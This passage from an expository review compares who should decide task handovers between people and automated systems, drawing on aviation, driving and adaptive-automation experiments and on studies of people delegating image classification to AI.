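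A simplified version shows how the comparison works below V1. Suppose that the computer always acts on the alert. Let *f* be the chance that the alert is false and *N* the cost of stopping for no reason. Let *e* be the chance that the pilot makes the wrong choice, at cost *W*, and *h* the chance that the pilot hesitates, at cost *D*. The computer should make the decision when:

*fN* < *eW* + *hD*

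Far below V1, plenty of runway remains, so hesitating adds little risk, and a pilot may catch a false alert that the computer would act on. Near V1, a second's hesitation can use up the runway needed for stopping. A needless stop also becomes more dangerous as speed rises, so the computer gains the advantage only if the added danger of delay outweighs the added danger of needless stops.

In the full analysis, Inagaki concludes that neither the pilot nor the computer should make the decision every time. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

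Under this scheme, the pilot would make the stop-or-go decision for most of the run. It is still a form of IntelSys-Decides, because the computer would apply a rule about who decides and the pilot could not change that rule in the moment. The result also depends on *f* and *h*. The case for letting the pilot decide is stronger if the sensor is less reliable or if training makes hesitation rarer.

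### Warning a driver or braking for them

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, apply a similar analysis to cars. The car in front brakes hard, and a distracted driver does nothing. The system can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Let *d* be the chance that it correctly detects both the danger and the driver's failure to act, and *r* the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning. Then:

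Chance that a warning prevents the accident = *d* × *r*

Chance that automatic braking prevents the accident = *d*

Since *r* cannot be greater than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, even with imperfect sensors. This assumes that the brakes work and are enough to avoid the collision. Asking the driver for consent would add the same kind of factor as a warning, because the driver would have to notice the request and approve it in time.

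Both designs react to false dangers equally often, but a false warning annoys the driver and may teach them to distrust the system, while sudden braking on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision. The system could make fewer of these mistakes by waiting for more evidence, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

Inagaki and Sheridan compare the probabilities without weighing the harm of false interventions. Consider a hypothetical 10,000 moments when the driver is not braking, ten of them dangerous. Suppose the system detects a real danger with probability *d* = 0.95, the driver responds to a correct warning with probability *r* = 0.8, and the system wrongly detects danger in one safe moment in 1,000. Automatic braking then prevents 9.5 accidents and warnings prevent 7.6, while either design reacts needlessly about ten times. Braking is better if the extra harm of a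 needless stop over a needless warning is less than about a fifth of the harm of an accident. If only one of the 10,000 moments is dangerous, that limit falls to about a fiftieth, so the case for leaving the decision with the driver is stronger when emergencies are rarer.

These calculations apply to braking and take-off, where a second matters. Writers on management make a case that does not depend on emergencies. In *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024) want organisations to divide decisions between people and systems to make the best use of both. They consider routine decisions about prices, traffic routes and stock levels safe to delegate, while people still typically make decisions about hiring and corporate strategy. They argue that organisations may lose efficiency, productivity and safety if people are reluctant to let go, but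 that systems with too much autonomy could make harmful decisions.

Much of this supports letting systems make *task* decisions. When a retailer lets software set prices, its managers have made the allocation decision. The case for IntelSys-Decides requires a further premise, that software would also be better than the managers at choosing which prices to set itself and which to leave to them.

### IntelSys-Advises: a prompt and a veto

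Those who favor advice agree with Rouse that busy people fail to notice when they need help, but they don't think the system must therefore decide. The system can propose the change, and the person, who may know about the new runway, can refuse. If judging a proposal takes less effort than noticing a problem and thinking of a solution, the person keeps control while giving the decision less attention. Inagaki describes an early form of this management by consent, called *executive logic*.

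In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) studied a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" when an engine fails, while the pilot keeps authority. The pilot no longer has to work out what "Engine failure" means at the current speed. This is advice about the task, since the display does not propose that the computer take over. But it shows that advice on who should do the task would also have to propose a specific change, not just report that workload is high.

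Advice can also warn people of an impending system failure, which a workload monitor would miss. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett complains that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help, so their human supervisors have to wait for something to go wrong and then step in fast enough to recover. A system that could detect its limits could recommend handing a task back before it failed, even if the person was not busy.

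The main objection to system advice is that the person has to judge it for every task it covers, often when they are busiest. Rouse argues that someone too busy to ask for help may also be too busy to evaluate an offer of it.

Defenders can reply that a system need not ask about every allocation. Aircraft collision-warning systems give an instruction such as "climb" only when they predict a collision and nobody has yet acted to avoid it. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but may disregard the instruction if they are certain that it is wrong. This too is advice about how to do a task rather than who should do it, but it suggests that people can use a veto under time pressure when the proposals are rare, specific and usually right. A system that asks less often, however, has to judge which allocations to ask about, and the person has to notice any that it leaves out.

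Another way to reduce the burden is to let the system act first and the person overrule it. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. The system could ignore the steering for a moment, or it could stiffen the wheel, so that a driver who is sure can still turn it. Ignoring the steering prevents more accidents when the system is right, but blocks a safe lane change when it is wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest, partly from simulator experiments, that people readily accept a system that does what they failed to do, but may resist one that stops them doing what they want.

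The stiff wheel gives the person a form of veto but does not ask for consent first, so it lies between IntelSys-Advises and IntelSys-Decides. It works best for actions that a person can overrule at once, as a driver can by pushing against the wheel. A doctor cannot easily overrule the reassignment of a scan that she did not know about.

### Who answers for the outcome

Billings's first premise was that we will ultimately hold the human controller responsible. He argued that nobody can fairly be responsible for something without full authority over it, so the controller must have full authority. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article on air traffic management, Dekker recalls Billings making this argument in conversation.

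The argument shows that authority and responsibility should go together, but not that both should go to the controller. An organisation could satisfy the principle by giving a system authority over some decisions and making the manufacturer, the employer or someone else answer for them. Billings's conclusion follows only if the controller will be blamed whatever happens. Courts and employers may indeed act that way, but they could change their practice.

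Inagaki and Sheridan use the link between authority and responsibility to reach a different conclusion. They argue that if an emergency leaves a person too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to blame that person just because the design gave them full authority. By that standard, an approval button that appears for half a second exposes the operator to blame without giving them control. Pritchett similarly objects that supervisors have to watch over systems that act on their own, yet cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome.

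Existing law may determine which arrangement is allowed. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan note that if this means the human must always be in control, automatic braking is not permissible, however many collisions it prevents. A country could respond by changing the rule, reading it less strictly, or accepting the collisions that automatic braking would have prevented.

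Experiments can show whether people had enough time and information to prevent a failure, which helps determine whether it is fair to blame them, but they cannot show who ought to be held responsible. A hospital that insists on a doctor's decision might reject a system that assigns tasks better than any person, even knowing that it will lose some accuracy.

### The factual disagreements

Apart from responsibility, the three views depend on claims that experiments can test. The table gives the result that would most help each one.

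| Question | Helps Human-Decides | Helps IntelSys-Decides | Helps IntelSys-Advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges better which tasks to hand over? | The person, even when busy | The system, even without the person's knowledge of the situation | Each catches mistakes that the other makes |
| Do people use a veto well? | They judge better without proposals to consider | They reject good proposals too often, or answer too late | They reject bad proposals much more often than good ones |
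| What does a handover cost? | Much more when the person did not ask for it | Little, whoever starts it | Little, if a prompt comes first |
| How do people work when a system assigns the tasks? | They lose awareness, skill or motivation | They do the remaining tasks as well or better | They stay involved because they approve the changes |

A system can be better than a person at deciding who should do each task and still lower the team's performance, because its assignments may require more handovers. Suppose the system's assignments produce four more correct answers per 100 tasks than the person's, but require 20 more handovers. If each extra handover causes an average of 0.25 mistakes, the team loses five correct answers and ends up one worse off.

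## Experiments that compare the arrangements directly

Most experiments on assigning work compare one arrangement with manual work or with automation that never changes. Cui's game-based experiment with 881 participants compared all three arrangements. Earlier findings were mixed on which was best, so Cui treated the person and the system as a team that makes decisions together, and derived four hypotheses comparing the arrangements' effects on team performance.

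Cui reports in the dissertation's abstract that the results depended on task uncertainty and the person's expertise, but does not give the direction or size of either effect. This is evidence against any rule that ignores the task and the person, but it cannot support advice such as letting experts assign their own work, because each factor could plausibly favour either the person or the system.

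An uncertain task may favour the person, who might have information that the system lacks, as the pilots did when the controller changed their runway. But uncertainty also makes results noisy, so someone who has seen only a few results will struggle to learn which team member is better at which task. A system that has recorded thousands of results may learn this sooner.

Expertise is harder to interpret because it can raise the team's score without anyone getting better at assigning the work. In the earlier worked example, the person and the system would both get 60 of the 100 tasks right, only the person would get another 12 right, and only the system would get another 20 right. Suppose training teaches the person to do ten of those 20 tasks, and the system assigns work as well as before.

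| | Person assigns tasks at random | System assigns tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 right | 84 right |
| After training | 81 right | 85 right |

The gap between the two arrangements halves, although the person still assigns tasks at random. A researcher could not tell from the scores alone whether experts choose better or lose less when they choose badly. Experts might even choose worse. If people keep too many of the tasks they find easy, as the proposal by Li and colleagues implies, an expert who finds most tasks easy could keep nearly all of them.

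### The person's command or the system's trigger

Earlier experiments compared two of the arrangements at a time, usually with far fewer people. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one by Kidwell and colleagues (2012) that compared Human-Decides with IntelSys-Decides. Students supervised several autonomous vehicles, which meant analysing images, detecting targets and planning routes. The automation could give a low, medium or high level of help. Under Human-Decides, the students asked for each change of level, while under IntelSys-Decides the level changed automatically as their performance rose or fell.

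The students performed better and felt more confident when they gave the command, but their workload was higher. Kidwell and colleagues suggested that making the decision keeps people involved and makes the system more predictable. The result goes against Rouse's prediction that busy people cannot spare the attention to ask for help. However, the rival system was weak because it could add help only after a student's work had got worse. O'Hara and Higgins give neither the number of students nor the size of the gain, so it is hard to know how far to trust the result.

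Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) found no such advantage. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, in both noise and quiet. One group switched the automation themselves. The system switched it for the other two groups, in response to events for one and performance for the other. None of the three groups did clearly better than the others.

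The groups did work differently. Johnson (2025) reports in *Teaming With Technology*, a statistical review of many experiments, that people who controlled the automation managed it more actively and were more self-confident. In this experiment and a related one from 2013, automation that reacted to performance sometimes left people feeling more burdened, tired and anxious. Johnson suggests that people may worry that the automation will take over when they falter. A more active operator might be better prepared for a failure, but scores for routine work would not show that benefit.

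Another possibility is to let either side start a change. In a 2013 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins also describe, a different Li and colleagues had students move a simulated robot arm into position. The students planned its path, chose the camera views and worked the hand controls. Automation could help with avoiding collisions and with following the path, and for each of these it could either guide the student or take control. The researchers compared four ways of setting the level of help:

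- a fixed level that never changed
- changes that only the student could start
- changes that the system started in response to the student's performance
- a hybrid, in which either could start a change and the student could override the system's

The hybrid generally gave the best performance and the lowest workload, and the students preferred it. Of the two triggers, they preferred their own command because it gave them more control and the system's changes sometimes confused them.

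Like Inagaki and Sheridan's stiff steering wheel, the hybrid lies between IntelSys-Advises and IntelSys-Decides. It may have succeeded because the system can act when the student fails to notice a problem, and the student can undo a change that comes at a bad moment. Another possible explanation is that the hybrid offered more chances to change the level of help, regardless of who started the change.

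### Suggesting a change or imposing it

In Li's robot-arm experiment, the system never needed the person's approval. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), a master's thesis, tested whether requiring approval makes a difference. Forty people new to the work handled simulated air traffic and used any spare attention to monitor a gauge, so poor monitoring served as a sign of overload. In one session, the computer suggested changes in the automation of the air traffic task, and the person had to accept them before they took effect. In the other session, the computer imposed them.

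This comes close to comparing IntelSys-Advises with IntelSys-Decides, although Cui's definition of IntelSys-Advises also allows unprompted changes. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) used the same kind of set-up, with tasks adapted from earlier experiments, including one by Kaber and Riley (1999).

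Clamann's participants did significantly better at the air traffic task during periods of automation that the computer had suggested than during those it had imposed. This favours advice, but the comparison may overstate its benefit. Suppose the computer proposes ten periods of automation, four of which would come at a bad moment. All ten count towards the average if the computer imposes them, but only the six good ones count if it suggests them and the person refuses the other four. Avoiding bad periods is a real benefit of a veto, but to measure it fairly, a researcher would have to include how the person performed by hand after each refusal.

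Clamann had expected suggestions to do harm in some cases. Judging a suggestion takes thought, so it should interfere most when the automation supports mental work such as analysing information or making decisions. Clamann found no evidence of this, which counts modestly against Rouse's objection to advice. But each person experienced only one of four kinds of automation, or none, so if Clamann divided the 40 people evenly, each group had eight. A comparison of groups that small could easily miss a difference between them.

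A driving experiment gave the opposite ranking. Itoh and Inagaki (2014), whose work O'Hara and Higgins summarise, put skilled drivers in a moving simulator and had them start lane changes while another vehicle was passing. They compared driving without help against three designs:

- an alert
- a stiffer steering wheel, which the driver could still turn
- a system that overrode the driver and steered to safety

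The override prevented collisions best, and the other two designs did about as well as each other. Drivers found all three acceptable but liked the override least. This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis of emergencies.

The two experiments do not contradict each other, because a controller managing a stream of aircraft has time to consider a proposal, while a driver about to hit a car does not. The experiments also measured different things. Itoh and Inagaki measured collisions and the distance between vehicles, which would not show how often an override blocks a safe lane change.

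### Average effects across many experiments

With so many small and conflicting experiments, pooling them is an obvious step. Johnson searched for studies published between 2000 and August 2025, found 280 records, read about 50 in full and kept 35. To put their results on one scale, Johnson used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations:

*g* = (average with adaptive automation − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

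A small correction then adjusts for sample size. Positive values mean improvement, so a positive value for workload means people felt less loaded.

| Outcome | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust in the automation | 0.40 | Wider; Johnson gives no figures |

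If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of the people without it. But people did their main task faster or more accurately in only about half of the studies. The null results mostly came from cases in which the ordinary automation already worked well or the designers had tuned the adaptive system badly.

These results do not show how the three arrangements rank. Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the system or the user started the changes, so the averages combine IntelSys-Decides with Human-Decides. The comparison group also mixes people working by hand with people using automation that never changed. Johnson recorded who had authority in each study but reports no separate averages for it. The recommendation to combine automatic changes with a quick human override therefore rests on a reading of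 individual studies, not on the pooled figures. The ranking of triggers has the same basis. Johnson found the largest gains from systems that respond to the person's state and the smallest from those that respond to performance, but does not give the numbers.

There are also reasons to doubt the averages. The analysis covers 35 studies, but the paper's reference list has only 22 works, several of them theoretical, so readers cannot tell which experiments were included. Johnson cites two studies in support of the workload result, Park and colleagues (2018) and Wang and colleagues (2020), that are missing from the list. The entry for the noise experiment by Sauer, Kao and Wastell names the wrong co-authors, and the links for two entries carry a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT. These faults do not prove that the calculations are wrong, but they mean that nobody can repeat them from the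 paper, which is a serious weakness in a meta-analysis.

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed much of the same literature five years earlier without pooling the results, which maktheir review a useful check. They too concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions they could not explain. But they repeatedly warned that a comparison with manual work cannot show whether the *adaptive* part helped. Wilson and Russell (2007), for example, used brain, heart and eye signals to decide when to help people controlling four unmanned aircraft. Performance rose by 50%, but the only comparison was with people who got no help.

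The measured benefit of an adaptive system can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose people score 60 by hand, 75 with automation that is always on, and 77 when a system turns the automation on and off. The adaptive system seems to add 17 points compared with manual work, but only 2 compared with constant automation. Averaging studies of both kinds, as Johnson did, gives a figure that doesn't measure the gain over either one.

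Experiments by Shaw and colleagues (2010) on Human-Decides have a related problem. Students controlling three unmanned aircraft tracked more targets when they could choose between manual control and partial automation, and more again when they could also choose full automation, which needed their approval only to launch weapons. Shaw and colleagues credited the wider choice, but the students with more options also had more powerful automation, so the gain may have come from the automation rather than the choice.

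Some experiments used a fair comparison. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) gave students a simulated reconnaissance mission under three conditions: no automation, automatic target recognition that was always on, and adaptive recognition, which came on only when a student's performance fell below a set level. Students noticed changes on the map best with adaptive recognition and worst with no automation. Calhoun and colleagues (2012) also found that people worked faster and more accurately with adaptive automation than with constant automation. Other results were mixed. In an experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011), adaptive help made no difference to how well students detected targets, but it reduced their workload and improved their trust and their understanding of the situation.

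The two reviews disagree about workload. Johnson reports that adaptive automation reduces it compared with either manual work or fixed automation. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation is likely to lower workload compared with manual work but raise it compared with fixed automation, because people have to follow the changes. Their own evidence does not fit the second claim well. In the 2009 and 2011 experiments, students felt less loaded with adaptive than with constant automation. Kaber and colleagues describe a similar result from experienced air traffic controllers, whose mental workload increased least when a planning aid came on only in heavy traffic. Johnson seems closer to the truth, at least for systems that make the changes themselves. When people have to command the changes, as in Kidwell's experiment, doing so does take extra effort.

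The reviews differ even more on failures. Johnson reports an average benefit for safety, but much of that category consists of indirect measures such as situation awareness. O'Hara and Higgins found just one experiment that specifically tested whether shifting work between person and machine helps people deal with a breakdown. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display during a simulated flight. Those who temporarily did the monitoring by hand became about 66% better at noticing failures afterwards. The result is encouraging, but in one version the changes followed a timetable, and in the other the timetable decided when a person took over and their performance decided only whether the automation came back. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a person or a system would choose better moments for the practice.

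O'Hara and Higgins concluded that there was not enough research to recommend one kind of trigger over another. Even so, every adaptive system they found in the nuclear industry left the decision to the operator. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose whether to run normal operations by hand, with guidance, or automatically. The system changes modes on its own only after a major disturbance, such as an emergency shutdown, when it returns to manual operation. The overload argument recommends the opposite, because people are likely to be busiest then. The design makes sense if the designers trust people more than the automation in abnormal conditions, which is Billings's argument. The industry's choice is evidence of what operators and regulators will accept, but O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on how such systems perform in nuclear plants.

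### Why the results differ

Experiments in which the system decides can differ widely, because the system might respond to a gauge, a brain signal or a run of mistakes, and each can lead it to give help at different times. In an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Sebok and colleagues (2003) isolated the effect of this timing. Students tracked a moving target, and one group got help whenever recordings of their brain activity indicated a rising workload. Each student in a second group got help at the same times as a student in the first, regardless of their own workload. A third group got help at random times. The first group tracked better and felt that their workload was lower than the other two groups did.

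Because the second group got the same help on the same schedule, the advantage must have come from matching the help to the person. A poor result for IntelSys-Decides may therefore only show that one system had a bad trigger. Researchers could use the same method to compare the arrangements. They would let one person decide when to hand over work, then impose those handovers on someone else. If both did equally well, the value of Human-Decides would come from when people choose to hand over work. If the first person did better, it would come from either knowing their own state or feeling in control.

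Results also depend on which part of a task passes between person and computer. Kaber and colleagues divided an air traffic controller's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. In tests with students, people coped better when the computer switched automation on and off for the first and last stages than for analysis or decisions. They point out that such automation can seem unreliable to its users because it comes and goes, sometimes without notice. A controller can look at the screen if the computer stops reading out aircraft positions, but taking over decisions takes longer because the controller has to reconstruct the computer's reasoning.

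Taylor and colleagues (2013) had students drive a simulated ground vehicle while watching for threats and for changes on a map. When the automation matched the mental demands of the task, students did better with adaptive help than with constant help. When it did not match, it helped much less and sometimes increased their workload. An experimenter who automated the wrong part of the task could therefore conclude that systems should not assign work, when the problem was the kind of help the system could give.

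When samples are small, chance adds a good deal of disagreement between experiments. If Sauer, Kao and Wastell split their 36 people evenly, each group had 12. Comparing two groups of 12 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, more than three times Johnson's average effect on performance. Detecting that average effect of 0.35 with the same reliability would take about 130 people per group. An experiment with 36 people could therefore find "no clear benefit" even if the benefit were large enough to matter. Experiments in which everyone tries every arrangement need fewer people, because they compare each person's results across arrangements, but practice in one session can affect the next.

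If Cui's 881 participants were divided evenly among the three arrangements, each would have about 290 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.23. Dividing each arrangement again by high and low uncertainty, and by high and low expertise, would leave about 73 people in each of 12 groups, so comparisons between those groups could detect only larger differences.

The earlier experiments could hardly have shown that expertise matters, since nearly all of their participants were beginners. O'Hara and Higgins describe the typical study as students with little training using a simplified version of a real system on a desktop computer. Nuclear operators are trained professionals who work in crews. If the best arrangement depends on expertise, as Cui found, even a consistent result from dozens of student experiments might not hold in a control room.

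The hardest problem is that a team's score combines how well the work was assigned with how well the team then did it. Suppose that a person and a system would assign 100 tasks in the same way, with 40 going to the person. The person gets 30 of those 40 right under Human-Decides but only 26 under IntelSys-Decides, because some tasks arrive unexpectedly and the work feels less like their own. The team scores four fewer under IntelSys-Decides even though the assignments are identical, so the lower score doesn't show that the system is worse at assigning work.

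Kidwell's result could have arisen because the students chose better moments to change the level of help, or because they worked harder when the choice was theirs. If they chose better moments, the system needs a better trigger. If they worked harder, a better trigger would not close the gap, but a quick way to refuse a change might. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to know how the person and the system would each have done on every task, including the tasks that went to the other. This is nearly impossible in a continuous simulated flight but much easier when the tasks are separate cases with known answers, as in the experiments by Fügener and colleagues on delegating image classification.

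## Who judges better which tasks to hand over

Image classification lets researchers score allocation decisions separately from the work itself, because every picture has a known right answer. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues scored decisions this way in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), using 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, people chose among ten labels, each illustrated with 13 example images. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s that gives each label a score that roughly estimates the chance that the label is right.

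The two main studies had 902 participants, all workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The first study, with 449 of them, compared four conditions:

- **AI alone.** The classifier labelled all 100 images.
- **People alone.** Each of 149 people labelled all 100.
- **People delegate.** Another 154 people had an extra button that passed an image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct label, whoever gave it.
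- **AI delegates.** The AI passed an image to one of 146 people whenever its best score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone.

| Condition | Images right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than those who worked alone, and they did significantly worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated, only three of the 146 pairs scored lower than the AI did alone. The exact threshold hardly affected the result, with accuracy above 84% for every value between 0.65 and 0.81.

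On average, the person and the AI would both get about 59 of the 100 images right, only the person would get another 13 right, and only the AI another 18. The choice of who does the work therefore matters for about 31 images. The AI's rule assigned about 28 of these to the member who would get them right. People assigned about 15 correctly, fewer than the 18 they would have assigned correctly by handing every image to the AI.

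In the fourth condition, all 146 people labelled the full set of images, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards which of their answers the rule would have used. This helps in comparing judgment because nobody received images from the AI, so neither the handovers themselves nor the feeling of taking orders from a machine could affect the result. But the 87% is therefore a calculated figure, and people who spend an hour labelling only the images the AI finds difficult might do worse.

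### Why people chose badly

People might delegate badly because they have no good rule, because they dislike handing work to an algorithm, or because they cannot tell which images they will get wrong. The second study, with 453 new participants, tried to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate freely, as before. Another was told to label an image themselves if their certainty was 4 and to delegate it otherwise. In the third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

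| Group | Images delegated | Images right |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule delegated more than twice as often, and about as often as the software did when it enforced the rule, so they were evidently willing to use the AI. But explaining the rule did not significantly improve accuracy, enforcing it helped only a little, and neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

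The remaining explanation is poor metaknowledge. In all three groups, people delegated the images they felt unsure about, but they judged difficulty poorly when the images were hard. Average certainty rose with average accuracy only among images that at least 70% of people could label correctly. Among harder images, one that 20% of people got right felt about as difficult as one that 60% got right, and in the first study people delegated both at much the same rate, a little under one time in five.

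These comparisons use averages for each image, so they could miss what individuals know about their own abilities. A dog breeder, for example, may know that she can identify a terrier that everyone else gets wrong. People's metaknowledge was poor, but their certainty ratings carried some information. With free choice, they were right on 87% of the images they kept with a certainty of 4, but only 43% of those they kept with a certainty of 1. Their choices of which images to hand over also beat chance. If people with 71.7% accuracy passed a random third of their images to an AI with 77% accuracy, the team should reach about 73.5%, but the group with the rule reached 76.7%.

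Part of the shortfall may also have arisen because people and the AI found some of the same images hard. In the enforced group, people kept about two-thirds of the images. If they got 87% of those right, the AI must have got only about 59% of the rest right, well below its usual 77%. This estimate is rough because the 87% comes from a different group, but it suggests that knowing when you are unsure is not enough. Delegating an image you would get wrong can't lower the score, but it raises the score only if your partner would get it right.

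The case against dislike of algorithms as an explanation is also weaker than Fügener and colleagues suggest. When people chose for themselves, they delegated 13% of images to an AI that they knew was right 77% of the time. When the software enforced the rule, people seem to have overstated their certainty about easy images, possibly to keep those images for themselves. In a later study with 289 people, half the participants delegated 1% of their images or fewer, although their accuracy averaged only about 53%. Some participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image, but this changed neither their accuracy nor how often they delegated. The researchers ran that study during the pandemic, when Mechanical Turk workers were less careful, so inattention may explain the results. But if people see the AI repeatedly outperform them and still don't delegate, something other than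 poor metaknowledge may be stopping them.

On these images, the classifier used a simple rule and was much better than people at deciding who should do what. For the question of who should assign the work, that result matters more than the reason for it.

### Newer experiments, and language models

The classifier was already old when the paper came out. A better one would leave fewer images that only a person gets right, so either side would gain less by delegating. The classifier was also unusually well suited to choosing which images to delegate. Its confidence scores for the 100 images averaged 0.769 and it got 77 right, so its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. A language model that drafts a contract or plans a week of work does not automatically provide one reliable confidence score for the whole job.

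Fügener and colleagues regard poor metaknowledge as a fundamental limit on how well people can work with AI, and they cite research in which training and experience hardly improved it. This is a reason not to assume that expertise helped in Cui's experiment by making people better allocators. In a more encouraging later study, *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) paid human experts to make repeated predictions, each of which they could delegate to an AI. Some of the experts first received explanations of how the AI reached its predictions. Their confidence then matched their performance more closely, and they delegated more often and more effectively.

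The explanations helped only when they showed experts that the AI's logic differed from theirs. This may be why feedback on right and wrong answers had no effect in the image study, since it showed people that they were wrong but not that there was something they hadn't considered. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks and different people.

Two other recent experiments examine the beliefs behind decisions to delegate. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, had 240 people make repeated delegation decisions and traced how their general confidence in themselves and in the AI turns into a judgment about a particular case. They describe a disconnect between these beliefs and what the collaboration achieves. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju ran a preregistered experiment in which 240 people completed 7,200 trials with a language model, to study how beliefs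 about the model carry over from one kind of task to another. This question arises because a language model, unlike an image classifier, handles many kinds of task. Someone who has seen it write good summaries has to decide whether to trust it with a tax calculation.

Choosing which tasks to hand over matters more with language-model agents, which carry out actions in other software. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studies an interface in which people can perform an operation on stored data themselves or tell an agent to do it. An error in reading a record does little harm, but a deletion is hard to undo, so whoever assigns the work needs to consider how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer jobs give the user fewer chances to step in, which makes the first instructions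 and the final check more important. Someone who delegates an afternoon's work badly may not find out until evening, whereas a bad decision about one image in a hundred affects only that image.

None of these experiments compares a language model delegating to people with people delegating to the model. The finding that the AI delegates better comes from a classifier with reliable confidence scores, and it may not hold for language models.

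### Difficulty, trust and self-confidence

Li and colleagues suggest cognitive aids that make a task seem less difficult, so that people don't hand over too many hard tasks. Whether such an aid helps depends on whether people underrate or overrate their own ability, so a designer has to measure that first. In the image studies, people delegated hard images more often than easy ones, but with free choice they delegated too few overall. An aid that made the images seem easier would probably have led them to delegate even fewer.

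Task difficulty may also affect automation use only through how people feel about that difficulty. Patton's (2023) Colorado State University dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports three experiments in which people could choose to use automation. In the first, a warehouse task with two levels of difficulty, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Difficulty didn't affect how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the second, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and automation use differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, automation use varied with how demanding people found the work and with changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

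Many people, then, roughly follow the rule of handing over a task when they trust the system more than themselves. The rule is reasonable, but it works well only if their trust and self-confidence are accurate for each case. As the earlier worked example showed, someone who knows only whether she or the system is more accurate overall cannot outperform the better of the two. To do that, she has to trust the system more in the cases where it is more likely to be right, and herself more in the cases where she is. Teaching people how reliable a system is in general can prevent the worst mistakes, but it isn't enough to make them good at assigning tasks.

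People do much better when they can watch both their own performance and their partner's. Maehigashi, Miwa and Kojima (2018), in *Delegation of a task to a partner*, had 41 students steer a circle along a winding line that scrolled down a screen. At any moment, a student could pass the steering to a partner or take it back. The researchers set the student's capability and the partner's separately to one of five values between 30 and 70, and changed both every 40 seconds. Half the students believed the partner was an automated system and the rest believed it was another person in the room, but it was always a program.

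Among those who knew they had a system, the share of time they delegated fitted this curve, where *P* is the partner's capability and *S* the student's own:

Share delegated = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.059 + 0.038*P* − 0.046*S*))

When the system was at its best and the student at their worst (*P* = 70, *S* = 30), the curve gives 79%. With the values reversed it gives 12%, and with both at 50 it gives 42%. The students therefore adjusted their choices substantially in the right direction, but slightly preferred to steer themselves when the two were equal.

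The results probably differ from those of the image studies because people could see errors in the steering task as they happened. When the circle drifted off the line, they could tell at once that whoever was steering was doing badly, whereas a wrong label on a picture of a terrier looks just like a right one. People may be adequate at assigning work when errors are immediately visible and each stretch of work resembles the last, but poor at it when each case is new and errors stay hidden. Medical scans and legal documents are closer to the second kind of work.

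Those who believed they had a human partner responded less to changes in capability. Even when they were the better performer, they delegated significantly more than those who believed their partner was a system. Trust predicted delegation to the supposed system (a correlation of 0.52) but not clearly to the supposed person (0.14). With 20 students in each group, these correlations are imprecise. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason to expect such a difference, since passing work to a colleague, unlike passing it to an AI, involves a relationship that both sides have to maintain. If so, people may be somewhat better at delegating to machines than to each other, at least when they can see the results.

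### Thresholds and learning to defer

The image study uses a *confidence threshold*. The system keeps a case if its confidence is above a set level and otherwise passes it to a person. The rule is easy to apply and explain, but it does not account for the person being better at some cases than others. The threshold of 0.717 was an average, and the system used it for images of both kettles and terriers.

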